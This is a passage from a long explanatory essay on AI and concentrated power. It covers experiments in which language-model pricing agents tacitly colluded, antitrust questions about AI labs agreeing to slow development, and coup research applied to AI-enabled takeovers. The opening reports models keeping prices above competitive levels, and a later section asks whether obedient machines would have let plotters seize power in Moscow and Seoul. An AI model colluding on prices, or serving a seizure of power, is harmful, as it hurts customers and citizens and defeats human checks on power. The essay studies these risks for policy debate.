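| Two patient models | 1.80 | 22 |
| Two that valued only the current round | 1.47 | 0 |
| One patient, one that valued only the current round | 1.62 | 10 |
| One that saw its rival's prices, one that did not | 1.58 | 7 |
| A model and a Q-learning program that kept learning | 1.58 | 8 |
| A model and a Q-learning program that had stopped learning | 1.51 | 2 |
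| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21 |

When one seller was less patient than the other, the price rise shrank by more than half, to 10 per cent, and not all of that was collusion. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the less patient one charged 1.60. By their demand formula, a seller that cared only about the current round would still have charged about 1.55, because its rival's high price made it profitable to charge more.

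Unequal data reduce the price rise even further, as the paper's theory predicts. If a seller notices a rival's cheating only with probability ρ, the rival must be more patient to keep to the collusive price. For two equal companies selling the same good, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ), where δ is the discount factor. The minimum δ is 0.5 if cheating is certain to be noticed, 0.67 if the chance is one in two, and 0.8 if it is one in four.

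A difference in size did little to prevent collusion. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed, though they took 458 rounds on average to settle, compared with 195 for two equal models. So a market is not necessarily safe from collusion just because one company has better AI than its competitors.

Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens with four sellers and breaks down with five. The evidence is less clear than it looks because they measured every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price should fall as sellers are added. With the other settings unchanged, their demand formula gives about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five.

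| Patient sellers | Average price | Rise above 1.47, per cent | Rise above the competitive price for that number, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22 | 22 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36 | 46 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11 | 23 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3 | 15 |

On this calculation, three sellers charged the full monopoly price, and four still raised prices by about as much as two did. The five sellers never settled on a common price, but they were charging well above the competitive level when the runs ended. The models had a discount factor of 0.95, which by the formula for identical goods would be enough to sustain collusion among 20 companies. The obstacle for the five sellers was therefore probably the difficulty of finding a common price rather than the incentive to undercut it.

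People seem to find tacit collusion harder. Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler found in 2004 that in laboratory markets without communication, pairs of people sometimes colluded, while groups of four or more almost never did. The comparison is rough because those players chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, but it is still some evidence that language models can collude tacitly in markets where people could not. Human cartels have usually needed meetings, quotas and sales reports to collude.

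None of these experiments included customers who could complain, managers who could step in, or new companies attracted by high prices. When Fish and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-4 different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the copy with the reminder about undercutting charged less than the other and earned more. A company that noticed this would have a reason to change its instructions, which might bring prices down over time.

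### Pricing software and the law

American law forbids agreements to fix prices, but tacit collusion is generally legal. If two programs separately learn to keep prices high, their owners probably aren't breaking the law, because nobody has agreed to anything.

Prosecutors have an easier case when people agree first and then use software to carry out the agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers. He had written code to set his own prices according to their agreement.

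Cases about shared software are harder. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage for using competing landlords' confidential data in software that recommends rents. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using rivals' current confidential data to recommend rents, and to train its models on such data only once it was at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues think their result on unequal data supports the government's theory, because prices were much lower when one seller could not see the other's.

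In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against guests who argued that Las Vegas hotels had raised room rates by licensing the same pricing software. The guests had not claimed that the software pooled the hotels' confidential information, and the hotels were free to ignore its recommendations.

Since January 2026, California has explicitly banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and has made it harder to get such claims dismissed early. New York has restricted software that coordinates rents among landlords. These laws do not clearly cover competitors that each use their own program and never share data or agree on anything, which is how the sellers in the experiments behaved.

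Officials have still warned companies not to blame their software. In May 2026 Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance", in a speech that Fish and colleagues quote. He argued that a company does not have a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

Regulators could try to control the instructions that companies give their models. In a further test with GPT-5-mini, Keppo and colleagues found that the model's pricing responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. But a regulator would have to run the model in a simulated market to see what prices it set, because reading the instructions would not be enough to judge their effect. In the GPT-4 experiments, a harmless-looking reminder about profit led to higher prices, and an instruction to prefer early profit, which in theory should have weakened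 collusion, made no difference.

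## Is an agreement to slow AI development a cartel?

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing on output as well as prices. In September 2026 the heads of four AI companies spoke in favour of developing the most advanced systems more slowly. Six days later some of their customers sued, claiming that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

### Why one pact fits two descriptions

Suppose two companies each spend $40 billion a year on new models, mainly to keep up with each other. If both cut this to $20 billion and neither loses customers, each saves $20 billion a year and customers wait longer for better models. If those models might be dangerous, the public also gains time to prepare. Supporters can call this arms control and point out that the naval treaty of 1922 also saved its parties money, while critics can call it a restriction on the output of better models. The companies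 would save the same amount even if the models were harmless, so we can't infer from the pact alone that they fear a disaster.

Companies that agree to slow AI development have the same temptation to cheat as members of a price-fixing cartel. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, and cartel members are in one too. Showing that competition keeps companies from slowing down therefore doesn't distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel. It matters more whether the danger is real, whether the agreement reduces it, and how much competition the agreement removes.

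### From the July statement to the lawsuit

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

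Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposes three steps, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. First, each company would give independent evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits. For example, they might require a model that is good at hacking to pass certain safety tests before anyone trains it further, or limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, governments would extend the limits to undemocratic countries and inspect for compliance.

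Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day, and Altman said OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. Amodei thought some cooperation would need the government to mediate or to issue a "narrow waiver" of competition law. Altman replied that the companies need not wait for one. According to Business Today, Chris Lehane, a senior OpenAI executive, also said that cooperation on safety did not require a waiver. Business Today added that the companies were reportedly planning an industry standards body.

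Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They allege that the coordination began with the July statement, but that most of it took place on the day of the essay (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

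The case is still at an early stage, and as far as public reports show, the court has not yet decided whether the companies made an illegal agreement. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). The judge refused to let it separate, according to Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (16 November 2026).

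The same companies now face a lawsuit for developing AI too fast. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reported that on 12 November four nonprofit groups asked a state court in San Francisco to stop them and Meta from developing or releasing new models. Both groups of plaintiffs could win, because a company that stops on a judge's orders has not conspired with anyone.

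### What the subscribers have to prove

The subscribers accept that any company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or even an exemption from competition law. They object to rivals privately agreeing to slow down together, which they say makes their subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably.

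An agreement does not have to be written down. In 1939 the US Supreme Court inferred one after a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to impose restrictions on competing cinemas. The letter named all eight, so each distributor knew that the others had received it, and they complied. Amodei's essay was a similarly open invitation. But the replies reported in the press do not include a common limit on computing power or a date before which nobody would release a model. Praising a slower pace does not commit a company to slowing down, and admitting evaluators does not reduce output. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if the companies had agreed on such terms in private.

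Anthropic's later decision to delay a training run is lawful if Anthropic made it alone. If its rivals then announced delays of the same length, a court might infer an agreement.

The form of any agreement would matter a great deal. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, including those that do nothing except restrict output, as illegal *per se*, which means the judge does not ask whether they did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight thinks a promise to slow down together would look much worse to a court than a joint investment in safety research that left each company to set its own timetable.

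### When a pact to prevent disaster could be lawful

The companies' most useful defence may be the doctrine of ancillary restraints. Under this doctrine, a promise not to compete can be lawful if it supports a larger legitimate deal and goes no further than that deal requires. For example, someone who sells a bakery may promise not to open another on the same street, because otherwise nobody would pay much for the business. William Howard Taft, then a judge and later president, gave the classic account of the doctrine in an 1898 case against iron-pipe makers who had rigged their bids.

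Suppose three AI companies set up a joint laboratory to test one another's models. A promise not to release a model until the laboratory had finished testing it could be an ancillary restraint, because early releases would defeat the purpose of the tests. A promise not to train larger models for two years would be much harder to justify as part of the same project. If the companies only promised to slow down, the doctrine would not help them, because the promise would not support any larger project.

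In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument similar to the claim that preventing a catastrophe justifies an agreement to slow AI development. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price because it thought low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a defendant cannot defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies would do better to argue that shared tests improve what customers buy, because customers can't tell whether a model is safe. A court can weigh that argument under the rule of reason.

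Courts often accept private safety standards for this reason, but competitors can abuse them. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an American fire-safety code. They recruited 230 new members to the association that wrote the code and sent them to its annual meeting, where plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury found that the steel conduit makers had broken competition law, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the vote as protected lobbying. An AI standards body would need rules against recruiting members to swing a vote, especially if large companies funded the body.

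### Would an exemption help?

Congress has written some partial exemptions from antitrust law. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research projects by the rule of reason, and projects that notify the government face limited damages. However, the Act generally does not cover agreements that restrict the members' other research, as an agreement to slow AI development would.

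The Defense Production Act of 1950 might fit better. It lets the president approve "voluntary agreements" between companies to meet a threat to national defence, and gives the companies a defence against competition lawsuits. Participants must keep records for the government to inspect. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Trump is unlikely to use it for a slowdown, since he has called the fear that AI will destroy humanity a hoax. Senator Josh Hawley, who has investigated OpenAI, has said he would never agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

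*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collects the views of unnamed competition experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One recalled that industries had often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. The page does not give the number of experts or a count of their answers, so it is weak evidence of what the profession thinks. A review letter would not stop customers from suing, while an exemption could.

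### Sacks's charge

David Sacks, an investor whom Trump chose in 2024 to advise him on AI, has accused the companies of building a cartel. The companies say publicly that they can cooperate on safety within the law, or that the government should supervise the talks. Amodei raised the legal problem himself, which members of a secret price-fixing ring would be unlikely to do. But openness doesn't prove good intentions, because many legal cartels of the past also published their agreements.

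Sacks's charge is stronger against rules that bind the whole industry than against a voluntary pause by the largest companies. New competitors have broken up many cartels, and a slowdown by the leaders alone would give other companies a chance to catch up. The leaders could expect lasting gains only if something also held back those companies, such as a testing rule that small developers could not afford. Trump has made nearly the opposite complaint, that strict regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it.

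### Two agreements among carmakers

Carmakers have twice been accused of using technical cooperation to hold back cleaner cars. The first case began with smog in Los Angeles. In 1955 the American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution-control devices royalty-free. This could have spread good devices faster, but it also meant that a company that invented one would gain no lead over its rivals.

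In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that the companies had agreed not to get ahead of one another in installing or advertising pollution controls. According to the government, in 1961 they delayed the introduction outside California, from the 1962 to the 1963 models, of a device that captured engine fumes. It also alleged that in 1964 they agreed to tell California that they couldn't control exhaust fumes before the 1967 models. After the state approved four devices made by independent companies, the carmakers found that they could equip their 1966 models with exhaust controls.

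The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting anything. They paid no fine but promised not to restrain work on pollution controls, to stop exchanging confidential information about it, and to license their existing patents to anyone free of charge. Because there was no trial, the case is good evidence of what worried the government but weaker evidence of how much the agreement slowed the technology.

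The European case concerned diesel cars. Injecting a fluid called AdBlue into diesel exhaust removes much of the nitrogen oxide, and a car with a larger tank can use more of the fluid between refills. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings on this system. In July 2021 the European Commission found that they had agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel before a refill, which assured each company that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required.

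The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler had revealed the cartel and so escaped a fine of about €727 million. All three admitted taking part. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, with no price-fixing or division of markets. The Commission told the companies that they could lawfully agree on two other things they had discussed, a standard filler opening and quality standards for the fluid.

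Defenders of an AI slowdown can fairly reply that it would delay the source of the danger, whereas the carmakers delayed the remedy. But companies could use the same meetings to delay remedies too. Companies that agreed on six weeks of safety testing might also agree that nobody would test for longer or advertise a safer model. A limit on large training runs could also delay safety research, if researchers need the most capable models to study how such models fail.

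### Washing machines and washing powder

European makers of washing machines notified the European Commission of an agreement that did restrict output, and the Commission approved it in January 1999 for a limited period. The companies, which had more than 90 per cent of the market, agreed to stop making or importing most of the least efficient machines. The Commission accepted that customers would have less choice and that some would pay more at first, but it calculated that buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills within nine to 40 months. It also estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra purchase costs.

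Several conditions kept the companies from abusing this agreement. Official energy labels showed which machines fell below the standard, so outsiders could check compliance. The companies still competed on price and could make machines as efficient as they liked. The Commission also saw the plan and could have rejected it.

Companies can break competition law while working towards a goal that regulators support. The detergent industry had a programme, supported by the Commission, to reduce the environmental effects of its products. From 2002, Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Henkel used their contacts in such a programme to fix washing powder prices in eight countries, although the environmental goal did not require them to discuss prices. When they made packages smaller, for instance, they agreed not to pass the savings on to customers. In 2011 the Commission fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever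 a total of €315 million. Henkel was not fined because it had reported the cartel.

The Commission's washing-machine calculation is much harder to do for AI. Suppose a six-month delay costs each of 50 million subscribers $5 a month, or $1.5 billion. The delay would break even if it lowered the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.15 percentage points. Many people who worry about AI would expect a larger reduction, but nobody can measure it the way engineers can measure a washing machine's electricity use. The calculation also leaves out what society loses if useful research arrives six months later. European law has some room to weigh a lower risk of disaster against less competition, while an American court would probably refuse to do so.

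### The 2026 proposals

The washing-machine agreement set a minimum that companies were free to exceed, whereas the diesel agreement discouraged them from doing better. An AI agreement is easier to defend if it sets a minimum safety standard and lets each company decide how to meet it.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Closest precedent | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Nothing, if each company acts alone | Supervisors inside banks | Evaluators pass secrets between rivals |
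| Safety tests before further training | Models that have not passed | Washing machines | Companies also agree not to exceed the standard |
| Common limit on computing power | All large models, safe or not | Cartel quotas | Companies save money with no gain in safety |
| Industry standards body | Depends on its rules | Steel conduit | Large members exclude competitors |

Supervisors inside banks are Amodei's own comparison, but they work for the government. AI evaluators whom a company could dismiss would have less independence.

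Of the ways to slow AI development, a limit on computing power most resembles both arms control and a cartel's quotas, because rivals can check compliance by counting. The companies could defend the limit more easily if they tied it to a particular danger and ended it once models passed an agreed test, but they would still need the government's permission. If Congress set the limit by law, the companies would not need a private agreement.

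It also matters whom the agreement leaves out. Amodei wants democratic countries to coordinate before others join, and his essay mentions slowing China's progress and widening the American lead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported that the state newspaper China Daily compared this to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing its guest list. An agreement that slows rivals more than its members can still reduce danger, but the rivals have the same reason to reject it that the Soviet Union had in 1946.

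## When do factional struggles end in a seizure of power?

A faction that loses a struggle for control of a state often gets no second chance, unlike a cartel, which can recover from cheating. Even so, most factional struggles never lead to a coup, and about half of all coup attempts fail. Political scientists have studied which countries are most at risk and why armies go along with some plotters but not others.

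### Factions and political breakdown

The best-known attempt to predict breakdowns is *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), by Jack Goldstone and other academics whose work the CIA funded. For the years 1955 to 2003, the researchers identified 141 episodes of civil conflict, instability or collapsed government in countries with more than 500,000 people, according to The Journalist's Resource. They then compared countries two years before an episode began with countries that stayed stable.

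One model sorted more than 80 per cent of cases correctly using only four facts about a country: its type of regime, its infant mortality rate, whether its neighbours were at war, and whether the state discriminated against a minority.

Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability were highest in partial democracies with factionalism, where groups compete to benefit their own members at everyone else's expense. Elections in these countries are open enough to be worth winning but too weak to restrain the winner. The odds of instability there were more than 30 times those in otherwise similar full autocracies. Partial democracies without factionalism were much more stable.

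An accuracy of 80 per cent is less impressive when the event is rare. Suppose that instability begins in 20 out of every 1,000 country-years, and that the model classifies 80 per cent of both the stable and the unstable cases correctly. It would predict 16 of the 20 onsets but also raise 196 false alarms, so only about one warning in 13 would be correct.

The model has also become less accurate. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that its predictive power varied a great deal over time and peaked between 1995 and 2004, the years Goldstone and his co-authors had used to test it. It did relatively poorly afterwards, only partly because of the 2011 Arab uprisings, which took place in autocracies. If the causes of instability can change within 20 years, a model fitted to the Cold War may be of little use for predicting instability in a country with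 very capable AI.

There is also some doubt about what "factionalism" measures. James Vreeland (2008) pointed out that the coding rules for this category mention political violence, so experts may have labelled some countries factional because fighting had already started. Measuring factionalism two years ahead reduces this problem, but unrest can build for longer than that. A later study, *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies*, reviewed every change in the regime data since 1955 and still treated factionalism as the most powerful warning sign. However, it comes from the same line of research and uses the same coding.

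### How often coups succeed

Goldstone's model treats a civil war and the end of a democracy as the same kind of event, so it does not show how often a faction takes over. Most researchers measure that with a list of coups that Powell and Thyne (2011) introduced in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* and have kept up to date. The list includes illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

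Powell and Thyne counted 491 coup attempts between 1950 and 2023, of which 245 (49.9 per cent) succeeded. They have since added others, including one in Niger on 29 August 2026, and warned at the time that substantial revisions were coming.

The success rate of coups depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed ones between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54 per cent. It also lists 281 conspiracies. Counting these as failures lowers the rate to 41 per cent, and including undiscovered plots would lower it further.

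A rate close to half might suggest that coups are a coin toss, but plotters choose when to act. Suppose that success is worth *B* to them, failure costs them *C*, and *p* is their chance of success. Acting is worthwhile when

pB ≥ (1 − p)C, which simplifies to p ≥ C / (B + C).

In the working paper *When Coups Win*, Capozza argues that plotters move as soon as their chances justify the risk, so the success rate mostly reflects how they weigh success against failure. If they think failure would be as bad as success would be good, they need at least a 50 per cent chance of success. If they think failure would be three times as bad, they need 75 per cent. Capozza's argument would explain why the success rate has barely changed while attempts have become much rarer. There were around a dozen attempts annually in the 1970s and four or five annually in the years after 2010, according to the Institute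 for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*.

If Capozza is right, AI could make coups much easier without raising their success rate. There would be more attempts, because plotters who would otherwise have held back would go ahead. Anyone looking for an effect of AI should therefore count attempts as well as successes.

The people best placed to attempt a coup are usually already close to the ruler. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik, 2012) examines dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process, such as an election. Svolik could establish what happened to 303 of them.

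| How they lost power | Dictators | Share, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by insiders | 205 | 68 |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11 |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10 |
| Assassination | 20 | 7 |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5 |

Svolik calls all 205 insider removals coups, even when no soldiers took part. In one of them, Leonid Brezhnev and other colleagues removed Khrushchev in 1964. The 68 per cent is a share of irregular exits only, not of all dictators' exits.

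A dictator's allies can restrain him only by threatening to remove him. If he takes slightly more power than they agreed to, they may not risk their lives to stop him. If he does this enough times, he becomes too strong for them to remove. Svolik thinks this should be rare, but Stalin and Saddam Hussein both became that strong. Stalin ruled until he died of a stroke, and Saddam until a foreign army overthrew him.

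AI that did the work of ministers and generals, or monitored them, could help more rulers reach that point. Svolik's figures therefore give more support to the fear that AI will help rulers keep power than to the fear that it will help outsiders take it.

### Why officers join the side they expect to win

Many accounts treat a coup as a battle. Edward Luttwak, who wrote a 1968 handbook on coups, emphasised secrecy, speed and tactical skill. War on the Rocks associates him with the view that the more competent side usually wins. Other accounts treat a coup as an election in which soldiers support whichever side they prefer, so a government that has angered its army will fall.

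In *Seizing Power*, Singh rejects both. He collected 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing people who had taken part in coups. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. An officer who picks the losing side may face prison or execution, and if the army splits evenly there could be a civil war. So each officer tries to guess what the others will do.

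A simple example shows how expectations about who will win can outweigh loyalty. Suppose an officer gets 10 if he backs the side he prefers and it wins, 6 if he backs the other side and it wins, and 0 if he backs the loser. Let *p* be the chance that the coup succeeds. An officer who prefers the government gets 6*p* on average by joining the coup and 10(1 − *p*) by staying loyal, so he joins only if *p* is above 0.625. One who prefers the plotters joins if *p* is above 0.375. Officers therefore follow their own preferences when *p* is between these two values, but all of them join the coup when it is higher and stay loyal when it is lower.

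Plotters therefore try to make success look certain, which Singh calls "making a fact". They often seize the main radio or television station first, because a broadcast reaches every officer at once and each knows that the others have heard it too. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that the plotters want to convince soldiers that nearly the whole military backs them and that any resistance is minor.

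Singh's best statistical evidence is that higher-ranking officers succeed more often. Generals succeeded in about two-thirds of their attempts, middle-ranking officers in about two-fifths, and junior officers and ordinary soldiers in under a third. A general can call other commanders to a meeting and tell them that the matter is settled, while a sergeant has to capture a radio station to get their attention. But generals also command more troops, so their success fits the battle theory almost as well. If Capozza is right that the actors with the least firepower succeed most often, that would favour Singh.

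The failed coup in Benin in December 2025 shows how hard it is to tell whether expectations or military force decide the outcome. About a dozen plotters broadcast from the national television station, occupied a military camp and took the country's two most senior army officers hostage. Nigeria then sent fighter jets, and West African states sent troops. Modern Ghana's *Benin's failed coup* argues that this intervention convinced anyone still undecided that the government would win. But it could do so only because it brought real military force.

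In Niger, frontline soldiers fought the military government's forces in the capital for several hours in August 2026. Salah Ben Hammou, who studies coups, argues in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that junior soldiers were angry about bearing the burden of a war against jihadists with little say in how it was fought. Their grievances help to explain why they rebelled, but not why they lost. According to allAfrica's *Mali: The Palace Guard Against the Trenches*, loyal troops regained control only with help from Russia's Africa Corps. Foreign troops are probably the closest thing today's rulers have to an army of machines, since they don't share local soldiers' grievances and have little reason to join a mutiny.

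The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that loyalty mattered more than messages and coordination in one of Singh's own cases. In the example above, loyalty would matter more if officers would rather lose with one side than win with the other.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials cut off President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. They wanted to stop a treaty that would have given the Soviet republics much more power. The next morning they declared a state of emergency and sent thousands of soldiers and hundreds of tanks into Moscow. They had an overwhelming advantage in troops and weapons.

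The plotters did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic. Alpha, a KGB special unit, was waiting near his country house that morning but received no order to seize him. Yeltsin drove to the Russian parliament, climbed on a tank and called the takeover illegal. State television news showed this that evening. Viewers also saw the plotters' press conference, where the hands of their nominal leader, Vice President Gennady Yanayev, were shaking.

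By the next day tens of thousands of people had gathered around the parliament. The plotters planned to storm it early on 21 August. Alpha's officers balked, and several generals made excuses or kept their men back. Later accounts differ over who refused outright and who was waiting to see which side would win. Three men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles near the parliament. In the morning the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, ordered the troops out of the city.

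The battle theory predicts the wrong winner here. Singh's theory does better, because the plotters let their main rival speak and looked frightened on television, which gave every commander a reason to wait. But the officers also resented political leaders for avoiding responsibility after Soviet troops killed civilians in Tbilisi in 1989 and in Vilnius in January 1991. Few commanders wanted to storm a building full of people for leaders who might later deny giving the order.

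### Seoul, December 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol was already South Korea's president, so his attempt to escape the limits on his power falls outside Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup. Political scientists call such an attempt a self-coup. At about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, he declared martial law on television. The army then issued a decree banning all political activity, including that of the National Assembly.

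Under the constitution, the Assembly can end martial law by a majority vote of all its members. The result therefore depended on whether 151 of the 300 lawmakers could reach the chamber before soldiers cleared it. Police blocked the gates, so some lawmakers climbed the fence. Their staff piled furniture against the doors.

Officers who controlled the airspace over central Seoul delayed the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because they did not know the purpose of the flight. Once inside the National Assembly, the soldiers moved slowly and mostly avoided violence. Their commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving this order, but the Constitutional Court found that he had.

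At about 1 a.m. all 190 lawmakers present voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about three and a half hours later, and the court removed him from office the following April. The delays mattered at least as much as any open refusal, because the soldiers would have found far fewer lawmakers in the building if the helicopters had landed 40 minutes earlier.

### Would machines have obeyed?

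According to the argument about AI-enabled coups, machines could do the work of the people who held back in these two cases. The table assumes that the machines would have obeyed the people attempting the takeover.

| Who held back | What they did | Would obedient machines have acted differently? |
|---|---|---|
| The Moscow plotters | Gave no order to arrest Yeltsin on 19 August | Only if they also made the decision |
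| Soviet television staff | Showed Yeltsin on the tank | Yes |
| Alpha and army commanders | Did not storm the parliament | Yes |
| Seoul airspace officers | Delayed the helicopters | Yes, if they had cleared the flight automatically |
| South Korean special forces | Did not drag out the lawmakers | Yes |

In Seoul, obedient machines would probably have stopped the vote. Yoon needed to control one building for a few hours, and he was the legal commander of everyone he sent there. Machines trained to obey both the law and the president would have refused only if they had recognised that a president may declare martial law but may not use it to shut down the Assembly. Korean officers had minutes to work this out, and many of them went slowly. A machine would need an equivalent, such as a rule that it must wait for a second authority's approval before entering a parliament.

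Stopping the vote might not have kept Yoon in power. The leader of his own party opposed martial law within minutes of its declaration, and Yoon would still have had to govern a country where courts, civil servants and millions of voters rejected it. To keep him in power, machines would have had to replace or frighten many people besides the soldiers in the building.

The Moscow case is less clear because the plotters were acting against their own president. Machines that obeyed the defence minister would probably have taken the parliament, but Gorbachev was the lawful commander-in-chief and refused to approve the emergency, so machines that obeyed him would have stayed in their barracks. In that case, the plotters would have had to secretly change whom the machines obeyed beforehand. The plotters were also hesitant, and replacing soldiers with machines would have done little to help if they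 were afraid to give the order, although it might have made them less afraid.

Machines might also be harder for plotters to bluff. A colonel who hears on the radio that the army has changed sides may do the same for fear of prison. A machine that checked every order against a list of authorised commanders would not respond to the broadcast. Singh's theory therefore suggests that automating an army would make coups by junior officers harder and a self-coup by the head of state easier.

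### OpenAI, November 2023

A company can have a similar struggle on a much smaller scale. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to do this, so it was not legally a coup. But four days later Altman and the board agreed on his return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

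The staff decided the outcome when more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered all of them jobs, which made the threat believable. Each new signature also made it safer for the next person to sign. Some probably signed out of loyalty, but many also stood to make money from a planned sale of shares that Altman's dismissal had put in doubt.

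Without its staff, OpenAI would have been worth very little to whoever controlled it. If AI systems had done most of the research, the employees' threat to leave would have been much weaker, and whoever controlled the systems and the computers they ran on would probably have won. That might have been the board. Human refusal does not always restrain the powerful, and in this case it protected a chief executive from the people who were supposed to oversee him.

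### Evidence that refusal matters less

Forethought's argument depends on human refusal being one of the main obstacles to seizing power. The coup attempts in Moscow and Seoul are famous partly because people refused to cooperate, so they are a poor sample for testing this. Several possible findings from a wider set of coups would weaken the argument.

Forethought's argument would be weaker if officers mostly refused after a coup was already collapsing, because their refusal would then be a result of the failure and not its cause. The airspace officers in Seoul delayed the helicopters before anyone knew the outcome, which supports Forethought's argument. Some of the generals in Moscow, however, may only have been waiting to see who would win.

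Researchers would also have to look for refusals in coups that succeeded. If, for example, somebody refused an important order in 60 per cent of failed coups but also in 55 per cent of successful ones, refusing would have made little difference. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) records the rank of the leaders of 474 successful and failed coups. Adding the time and source of each refusal to a list like this would make the comparison possible.

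If the main danger to rulers is that soldiers will refuse orders, rulers who can replace unwilling soldiers with foreign troops or mercenaries should survive coup attempts more often than similar rulers who can't. If they don't, replacing soldiers with machines might not help much either. The comparison would have to account for how much danger each ruler faced, because those who hire foreign protection are often the ones in most danger.

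Capozza argues that adding people to a plot does nothing by itself, because success depends on arms, command and closeness to the ruler. If so, plotters have never needed many helpers, and replacing those helpers with machines would change little. But a small group can succeed only if thousands of other armed people decide not to stop it, so AI would matter most if it replaced the people who might otherwise have intervened.

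## Do regulated companies come to control their regulators?

A company can profit from the state's power without seizing it if officials write or enforce rules in its favour, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did for established American airlines. Scholars have argued since the 1950s over how common this kind of regulatory capture is and what would prove it. Some critics think the largest AI developers seek influence over regulators to get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and others think they seek it to avoid rules altogether.

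### Why a few companies can beat millions of customers

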